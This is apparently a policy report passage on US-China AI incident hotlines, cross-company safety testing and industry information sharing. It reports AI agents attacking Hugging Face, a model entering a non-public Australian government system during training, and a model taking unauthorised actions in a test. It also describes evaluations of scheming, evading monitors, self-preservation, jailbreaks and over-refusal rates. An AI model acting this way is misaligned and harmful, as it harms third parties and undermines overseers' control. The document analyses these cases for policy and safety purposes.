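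After meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both governments' announcements. The White House text of 25 September announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text of 26 September says the channel is "for AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November in the American text and in November in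 the Chinese one. These differences are small, and the two texts agree on the main points.

The leaders apparently agreed to have a channel but left the procedure for later. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. A week later, Bessent was still telling Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept one.

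In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Companies do most of that testing, so a useful exchange would need their methods and probably their staff. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include pre-release testing. The same article says that, as of 17 November, nothing public showed who would staff the channel, what was reportable or what either side should do after an alert.

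The leaders met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Xi called for the two countries to communicate more closely about AI risks and to keep the technology under human control, and that details of the channel were expected within days. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent later said on CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The American broadcaster VOA observed that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. An oral understanding about armed forces gives a company nothing to carry out.

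The two governments then set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. No text published by early December appears to define an incident, specify who answers the line or give companies a task. Trump and Xi were by then days away from another meeting.

Officials have also described the threshold in different ways. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, while the fact sheet refers only to "SI incidents" and the November speech to "serious" ones. An agent that entered a government website and took nothing might be a serious incident without threatening national security. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A different company, or none, would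 hold the facts in each case.

There are better clues about who might staff each end. Bessent and He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue, which took place under the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Preparations for the November round used the same mechanism. If the channel stays there, an alert about a rogue agent would pass between officials who work mainly on tariffs. It helps that these officials meet often and know each other. But a treasury has few people who can read an agent's records, and the Geneva talks showed how easily a conversation about AI safety turns to export controls.

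Military channels between the two countries are more developed. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a state-media report, says that in November 2026 a working group on crisis communication met in Washington and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai, where officers reviewed how both sides had applied their rules for air and maritime encounters that year. A ship's captain can follow those rules when a foreign vessel comes close, but no comparable rules exist for an engineer at an AI company who finds an agent on a foreign server.

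Bessent, who proposed the channel, told Axios that "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility". He said that the government's reviews of models were voluntary, although the administration reserved the right to intervene if a lab went ahead despite safety concerns. He expected companies to behave responsibly, but nothing he said would oblige them to supply the channel with information. Lim and Kok list private-sector involvement among the elements the plan lacked.

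Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and an agreed list of reportable incidents could look to him like a step in that direction. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees more value in a limited channel, because the two sides can use it without trusting each other first. He would still want named contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures. Without these, a company could not know whether it was time to do its part.

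### How long did notice take in 2026?

Two incidents at OpenAI give some idea of how fast a company can supply the facts. In one, its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the other, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government system.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics |
|---|---|---|
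| Access | 11–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| First disclosure or discovery | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI learned of the access in August |
| OpenAI connected it with its own systems | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the Australian government | Does not apply | 10 September |
| From first access to OpenAI's attribution | 9 days | 44 to 74 days, depending on the date in August |
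| From first access to notice | Does not apply | 84 days |

The Hugging Face case moved quickly, partly because Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had its answer four days later. Outsiders who wanted more than OpenAI's own account had to wait another 37 days, until METR and Redwood, two independent AI safety research groups, published reports on 26 August (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

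If the same attack had hit a Chinese company, its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from 11 July onward without knowing where they came from. By 16 July the attack would have been public, and officials would have been under pressure to name a culprit. They would probably have suspected criminals or a foreign intelligence service, since an accident in an American company's test would have seemed far-fetched at the time. If they had traced the activity to the United States, an accident would have seemed even less likely.

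A channel that carried only alerts would have done nothing before 20 July, because Washington would have had no alert to send. If the channel had also carried questions, Beijing could have asked on 14 July whether any American laboratory recognised the activity, and American officials could have passed the question to the few companies able to run so many agents. The companies would then have had to search their records within hours. None of the public statements provides for such enquiries, although one might have saved several days in this case.

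The Medicare case went much more slowly. A state that had detected the foreign entry into a government health system in June would have heard nothing for twelve weeks, and would have had good reason to call it espionage. A state that had missed the entry would not have known about it until 10 September, when it would also have learned that the company had known since August. An ally might attribute the delay to an internal investigation, but a rival would ask whether the American government had also known, and what it had done with the access in the meantime.

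OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. A rival government would find such a report hard to accept from the intruder's developer nearly three months later, when some of the traces in the government's own systems might be gone.

Most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. Faster paperwork could have shortened only that second period, because the longer delay was a failure to notice. For a hotline, then, how closely a company monitors its agents may matter more than how quickly it reports a problem.

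These cases are an imperfect guide to a crisis between rivals. Both involve the same company in the same summer, although Veja mentions similar reports about other laboratories. Hugging Face is a private firm and Australia is an American ally, so nobody was close to retaliating. Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the hacks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks a hotline would be "a step in the right direction", but finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. According to EconoTimes, he also argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice.

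### What companies must tell their own governments

A company can be legally required to notify its own government of AI incidents. California, New York and the European Union have each set deadlines for reporting such incidents.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
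| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state government |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

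The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code asks for an initial report, followed by fuller ones. This suits a crisis, when a partial account on the second day is more useful than a complete one on the sixtieth.

Under all three sets of rules, the deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so none would have run during the weeks when OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare access. The deadlines would have applied afterwards if the event had qualified and the rules had been in force. Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, it took ten days to tell the Australian government, longer than New York's 72 hours or the EU's five days for a cybersecurity breach. California's 15 days could have been enough, depending on when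 OpenAI found out.

The event might not have qualified under California's SB 53. The law covers stolen model weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A quiet entry into a foreign statistics service, with nobody hurt, probably fits none of these categories, yet it could persuade a rival that it was under attack. The legislators were concerned with physical harm and large losses, so the law can miss events that do no damage but start the kind of misunderstanding a hotline has to deal with.

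The reports also go to the wrong offices for this purpose. SB 53 sends them to an emergency agency in Sacramento, which does not communicate with Beijing. The law allows the agency to pass a report to the federal government but does not require it to, and nothing in the reporting duty sends a report to the Treasury, which seems to run the American side of the channel. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table without the official on the hotline learning of the incident.

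In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri makes a broader objection to all incident reporting, that notice helps only after something has gone wrong. He calls the channel a good first step but thinks the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. This is fair, although the OpenAI cases complicate it a little. In the Medicare case, the model damaged trust during internal training and evaluation, so a duty that began at release would have come too late.

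### Should companies have a line of their own?

The main argument for letting a company speak directly to a foreign government is that each handover delays the message, and officials who do not understand an incident may describe it badly. Direct contact also removes the risk that the company's own government will withhold the news. Some chief executives have gone further and called for a global alert system.

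Companies already notify governments directly. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access, and an American developer reports to officials in Brussels under the EU code. In both places the company has customers and a legal presence, so it has reasons to be candid and the authorities have some power over it. Neither is true of OpenAI or Anthropic in China, where they do not offer their models.

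An American company can also be the one that learns of a problem with a Chinese model. Bessent told Axios that Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that the incident had helped Beijing see how powerful the technology was. If Anthropic had needed to warn someone quickly, the obvious recipients would have been Moonshot AI or the owner of the data, and it would have been strange to go through two finance ministries to reach them.

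A company with direct access to the hotline is poorly placed to answer the question a rival most wants answered, which is whether the American state was behind the intrusion. OpenAI can say that it received no order from an intelligence agency, but it can't speak for the agencies, which might have used its model without its knowledge. Only the government can give an assurance that they weren't involved, and it would risk its credibility if that assurance proved false. A company's message might even do harm if it arrived first and the government's account then differed in some detail.

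American export rules cover some technical information, so a company might need permission before explaining an incident to a Chinese official. The company would also be admitting fault to a foreign state while its lawyers were preparing for court. And if a dozen developers could each call Beijing, Chinese officials would have to work out which callers were genuine during what might be an attack.

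Routing everything through governments avoids most of this but keeps the delays. A better arrangement would probably separate two kinds of message. Facts that help a victim stop an intrusion, such as which accounts to block, could go straight from the company's security staff to the victim's or to a national emergency response team. Statements about intent and promises about what happens next would go through the governments. The company would copy its own government on the technical message so that the two accounts matched. This is compatible with a suggestion from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who, according to EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

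The agencies that maintained the 1963 hotline only had to keep the line running, whereas an AI company would supply the content of the message. It would need someone on duty at all hours, a named official to call, and records good enough to answer a question from Beijing the same day. The American government could ask for all of this without China's consent and before the two sides had agreed on what an incident is.

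## Have companies tested each other's models and shared safety information?

Companies can try two of the workshop's measures, joint red teaming and incident sharing, without waiting for governments. American companies have tried both since 2023 but have been careful about what they let competitors see.

The public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023, which Shoker and colleagues cited as a precedent, gave competitors the least information. An engineer from a rival company who took part would probably have learned little more than a customer could learn at home. The companies risked some public embarrassment, so they were evidently willing to let strangers look for faults in their models.

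### The joint evaluation of 2025

Two years later, in the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

Both companies used the public API, the interface through which programmers pay to use a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models that would have interfered with the tests, which it does not do for ordinary customers. Neither company gave the other an unreleased model. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quotes it at length, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

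| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models under test | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What the testers looked for | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, skill at evading oversight | Following the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards), invented facts, scheming |
| Main method | An AI agent held thousands of simulated conversations and an AI judge scored them | Sets of difficult prompts, and 13 simulated tasks that each model attempted 100 times |
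| Models for comparison | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |

Anthropic's most worrying result was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, when their standing instructions encouraged it, often helped simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear material, build a bomb or plan an attack on a sporting event. A direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests, but it refused harmless requests more often, in about 4% of the extreme scenarios compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

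OpenAI found that both Claude models protected a secret password perfectly, as o3 did, and were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They scored lower than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that the automatic grader had caused most of the gap by marking polite refusals as failures. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often but also made up more of what they said. The two companies' models hardly differed on the scheming tasks, which pressured a model to break a promise or fake a result.

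Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have made the other look bad, although as competitors they had a reason to. Anthropic reported that its models were better than OpenAI's at carrying out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, although it thought most of the difference came from general competence in its test set-up. OpenAI corrected a result that had favoured its products. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This probably made the reports more accurate, but it also gave each company a chance to object before anyone else had seen the findings.

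Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic had built its main testing tool for Claude, and the unfamiliar format probably explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had designed almost all of its scheming tasks by searching for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the tasks might have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. The tests also left out finished products such as ChatGPT, which have extra instructions and filters, and neither company tried to estimate how likely the bad behaviour was in ordinary use.

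The results were already becoming outdated when they appeared. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that August, and Anthropic had already tested Claude Opus 4.1 and found it less likely to help with misuse. Both companies have since released much more capable models, so the exercise is now more useful as evidence about how competitors can test each other than about their current models.

OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and hoped they would show how to evaluate safety across the industry. But Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of the company's work because they take so much organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers.

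### The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short item from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reports that the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would get API access to the other's models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise to keep none of the other's data.

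Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations as still under way on 22 September. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a summary saying that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The Information's headline fits the second account better, because "neared" suggests that the talks had ended without a deal. But Ehsan wrote for an investment site and relied on a programme's summary of someone else's reporting, so even the collapse remains somewhat uncertain.

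Nobody has given a public reason for it. Ehsan infers two possible reasons, one of which is liability. If a competitor warns a company in writing that a model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the warning could become evidence in court. Elon Musk, who floated a similar testing scheme, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". This explanation fits the proposed contract imperfectly because the contract covered only models already on sale, though a company that kept selling a model after a warning might still be liable. In 2025 the companies had published each other's warnings, but by then OpenAI at least had a newer model to point to.

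The other possibility is copying, since a tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The promise to keep no data was presumably meant to deal with this. If it covered the models' answers, testers would have had to delete the transcripts and could not show a sceptic what the models did. But copying seems an incomplete explanation, because paying customers can collect answers too, and the reported terms gave testers access only to products that customers already had.

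Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has since called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have revived the contract, but by September they were cooperating on safety with Google DeepMind, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. That arrangement raises antitrust questions.

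Judging by its reported terms, the contract offered no deeper access than the companies had already given each other in 2025, yet it involved lawyers and seems to have failed. A pilot between researchers may be easier to arrange than a standing obligation, especially once the models are worth more and the possible harms are greater.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

Companies can also share the results of their own tests with each other. The main arrangement for this belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In June 2026, its executive director told the US Congress that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

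The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way of poisoning a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including details of who might be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, to attack computer networks or to act without human control.

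A working jailbreak is more useful to a competitor than anything in the reports published in 2025. If Anthropic finds a phrase that makes Claude explain how to grow a pathogen, OpenAI can try the phrase on its own models the same day. But Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI not to use the phrase against Claude or leak it. News of a worrying capability can be even more sensitive, because it may reveal how far a company's research has got.

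The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing among its members as voluntary and says that experts and lawyers from the companies spent a year defining its scope. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. That is encouraging, but the report comes from the companies' own association, and outsiders cannot inspect the exchanges. One contributor to an online discussion noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public either, which made it impossible to find out whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

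Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers exploit models that developers had not yet fixed. Secrecy about the agreement's rules is harder to defend, since a company could reveal how quickly members should report a dangerous capability without revealing the capability.

The small membership also limits what the agreement can do. The six members that Meserole named do not include xAI, any Chinese developer, or Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. Governments do not automatically receive the information that firms exchange. In a brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that a developer may choose to tell officials about a new capability or early findings from red teaming, and it calls for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage this. Until a developer does so, the officials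 who run a hotline may know less than the developer's competitors.

### What another state learns

These exchanges have been useful for model safety. Each company in the 2025 exercise learned about faults in its products and mistakes in its methods, and when one company shares a jailbreak, others can use the information to protect their users. But a foreign government's question is whether it can believe what American companies and officials tell it about American AI.

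The joint evaluation helps a little with this, because a competitor gains little by hiding a company's faults. Its unflattering account is therefore better evidence than the company's own system card. The argument is weaker if the two companies have agreed to be gentle with each other. Ehsan similarly warns that two dominant companies could certify each other's models and raise the cost of entering the market without making anyone much safer.

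A Chinese official would have more serious doubts, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American firms and their government could ask both to leave out the same finding. Nothing suggests that it did so in 2025, but the official has no way to check. The tests also didn't cover the models that would worry a rival most, such as unreleased models or versions for the armed forces, so Beijing can't learn what the Pentagon has from a published result that Claude Opus 4 resists a certain trick.

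The reports could also help an attacker. OpenAI wrote that the Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past, which is as useful to a foreign intelligence service that wants to misuse a model as it is to anyone defending one. The companies accepted this risk, perhaps because the trick was already known or they expected to fix the weakness.

The Forum's agreement gives a rival government even less reassurance, since the exchange is private. Information about threats can include the identity of suspected attackers, and some of those suspects will presumably be Chinese, given the accusations of model copying that American companies and officials have made. Beijing could therefore see a defensive arrangement as six American companies pooling intelligence about China. The Forum's members still have to defend their systems, but their agreement is a poor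 template for building confidence between rivals.

### What a test across borders would need

If OpenAI and China's Moonshot AI agreed to test each other's models, Moonshot would gain access it lacks, while OpenAI could already test Moonshot's published models without asking. OpenAI would therefore gain little unless Moonshot let it examine something unreleased, and Moonshot would then ask for the same.

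The two companies would have to agree on the tests, because a tester's habits can easily affect the score, even with goodwill on both sides. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic used two automated testers, and o3 did better than the Claude models on most measures with one but no better with the other. OpenAI also noticed that the Claude models withstood some attacks in rarely used languages, apparently because they did not understand the request. A Chinese model tested only in English, or an American one tested only in Chinese, might look safer than it is for the same reason.

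The two sides would need to agree even on the number of attempts. OpenAI ran each scheming task 100 times per model. If a model misbehaves once in every 100 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will show no misbehavior, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A company that wanted a clean result could therefore argue for a short test. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as harmful. They could probably agree about nerve gas but not about political speech, so a first exchange would do best to cover only weapons and attacks on computer networks.

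The next difficulty is access, because a tester who uses an API cannot see which model is answering. A company that wanted to impress a rival could send the rival's questions to a more cautious version. OpenAI and Anthropic could trust each other not to do this. Moonshot and OpenAI might need to run the model at a neutral site, where both could confirm that it was the version on sale and neither could take a copy away. The model's owner would also learn from the questions which dangers the tester takes seriously.

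Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes talks between American AI companies and independent evaluators who would work inside their offices. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One person familiar with the talks mentioned having staff watch the evaluators, or barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Another described arguments and redactions when a trade secret was also relevant to a model's risk. A Chinese engineer in the same office would raise all these concerns, as well as a national security concern.

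The most sensitive tests would also need permission from both governments. To judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a specialist has to ask detailed questions and recognise a correct answer. Bowman and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 explained how to weaponise anthrax, but they removed the steps before publication. A foreign tester who got the same answer would see those steps. American export rules can cover such an answer, and nuclear secrets are protected even more strictly, so a company that ran this test with a Chinese partner without permission could be breaking the law.

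The partners could reduce the problem by testing only whether a model refuses, and stopping it before it answers. This would test the safeguards but not how much dangerous information the model could provide if someone removed them. The partners could also use harmless substitutes, such as asking for the steps to grow a safe bacterium that needs similar skills. That would give a rough measure of ability, and the two sides would have to decide beforehand how much real danger a good score indicates. For the remaining questions, each government could appoint a few cleared specialists and allow them to report only whether the model had passed.

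### Testing through government institutes

A government testing institute would avoid some of these problems. It has no competing model to sell, so companies have less reason to fear that it will copy their products. It can employ people with clearance to read dangerous answers, and its government can make commitments to another state based on the results. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI concluded that bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, were particularly valuable for making tests easier to standardise and repeat.

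The nearest existing example of a test across borders is the British institute's test of a recent American model, though Britain and the United States are close allies. Nolan (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. This was one of two incidents after which Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks. Britain and the United States could treat this as a technical failure, but if an American model had done the same in a Chinese government laboratory, a test meant to build confidence might have caused the kind of incident that a hotline exists to explain. Rivals would need to keep such a model on machines with no connection to the outside world, and to agree in advance on what to do if it got out.

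A government institute also has a weakness that a company lacks, because it belongs to the same state as the intelligence services, which would be interested in a method for making a rival's model misbehave. Washington would have to assume that whatever a Chinese institute learned about GPT or Claude could reach Chinese hackers, and Beijing would assume the same about CAISI. Each institute could instead test its own country's models and send the other a score. This would protect both countries' secrets, but each would have to trust a score it couldn't check.

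One compromise could follow the example of the Open Skies flights, which had mixed teams on board. Specialists from both institutes could sit in one room while the host ran an agreed test on its own model. The visitors would see the answers without touching or copying the model, and they would choose some of the questions on the day to make it harder for the host to prepare the model for the test.

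The exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected in November 2026 would be much more modest. The two governments could first agree on a set of questions about, say, attacks on hospital computers, and each could publish how its companies' models scored. American testers could then repeat the test on any Chinese model with public weights, but Chinese testers would need the American companies to give them access to GPT or Claude.

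## Do companies talk with their foreign rivals about safety?

American AI companies have discussed safety with Chinese experts since at least 2023, but few of those experts have worked for Chinese competitors. The best-known meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times revealed them in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere attended, along with Chinese participants from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. Despite that misleading headline, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part, according to DailyAI.

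The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions, led the talks. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) notes that the participants discussed misinformation and threats to social cohesion. They also discussed how to encourage investment in safety research. One source told the Financial Times that international standards would be impossible without agreement among this group. The talks were secret from the public, but the organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. The talks seem to have produced no joint statement, so it is hard to tell whether they changed anyone's policy.

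A year later, American and Chinese companies worked together on a less delicate subject, security standards for large language models. In September 2024 a group that included Ant Group, Tencent, Baidu, Microsoft, Google and Meta announced this joint work, done through the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva, according to GZERO's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. Companies can write such standards without telling each other what their unreleased models can do.

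In April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, organised an unofficial meeting in Singapore that Anthropic staff attended. Anthropic had just announced its Mythos model and was withholding it from the public. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed the company to let Beijing use the model, and Anthropic refused, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. The request did not officially come from the Chinese government, but it alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council, some of whom concluded that Beijing would try every possible route to the model.

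Anthropic has since lost some of its freedom to decide such requests. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

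The most durable dialogue is an academic one, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have run since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds, while China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts 12. Two private foundations fund it. Its main product is a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. That is a modest result for seven years of meetings, but more than the Geneva or Singapore talks have produced in public.

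### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies have begun to take part in such discussions. In May 2026 Fu Hongyu, director of the AI Governance Center at Alibaba's research institute, joined scholars with long experience of Track II on a Tsinghua CISS podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). The programme notes describe industry's contribution as "first-hand experience" and list frontier model safety and open-source AI as subjects on which technical communities could cooperate. Alibaba publishes many of its models, so its engineers are well placed to explain which safeguards still work after outsiders modify a model.

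Chinese developers had already made detailed promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to:

- appoint a leader and a team responsible for safety, and manage risks throughout a model's life;
- red-team models before releasing or updating them;
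- protect training data and users' data;
- secure their hardware and software, and prepare for security incidents;
- tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks;
- study the dangers of newer systems, such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

The signatories wrote that such commitments are "key to earning the trust of the global community", which is close to the language of confidence-building. But the text does not commit companies to telling foreign developers or governments about accidents.

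Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese companies' commitments with those that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. They differ most over red lines. In Seoul the companies promised to define intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. The Chinese companies promised only to set "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government was relying on AI for economic growth.

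Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. More Chinese companies had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025), so several Chinese developers have also accepted the stricter wording.

The Chinese commitments also have closer ties to the state. China's industry ministry guides the alliance that organised them, and Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance helped to shape regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A promise by Alibaba or Baidu may therefore give a rival government an early sign of what Beijing will require. These ties also make it harder to believe that a Chinese developer at an unofficial meeting is speaking only for itself.

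### What experts expect from official talks

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a survey in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven of the thirteen participants were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked in Track II dialogues or AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

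Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had reached an understanding in 2024. The other was using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, nuclear risk scored well again, along with chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state actors.

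Kimmel did not test why one group was more hopeful, but suggests that years of failed talks had worn the negotiators down. China suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. A 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking soon failed, partly because it depended on "intent", which neither side trusted the other to judge. People in Track II meetings have less experience of such failures because their talks do not have to produce an agreement that someone must enforce. They are also self-selected, since people who think cooperation is hopeless are unlikely to spend years on it.

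We cannot tell from the survey which group is right. It had only 13 participants, whom Kimmel found through professional contacts and referrals, and the group of negotiators included no former Chinese officials. Its questions were about what governments could achieve, so a low score does not mean that companies could do nothing.

Companies own the AI models that find software flaws, and Anthropic already runs a programme for finding and repairing such flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026. It included no Chinese institutions, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep access to American models off the official agenda because the subject is so contentious. So software repair, one of the two topics that the former officials considered feasible, depends on tools that Washington is least willing to share. An American company could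 partly get round this by finding a flaw in open-source software and publishing the repair, which Chinese users could install without access to the model.

### What companies can and cannot bring

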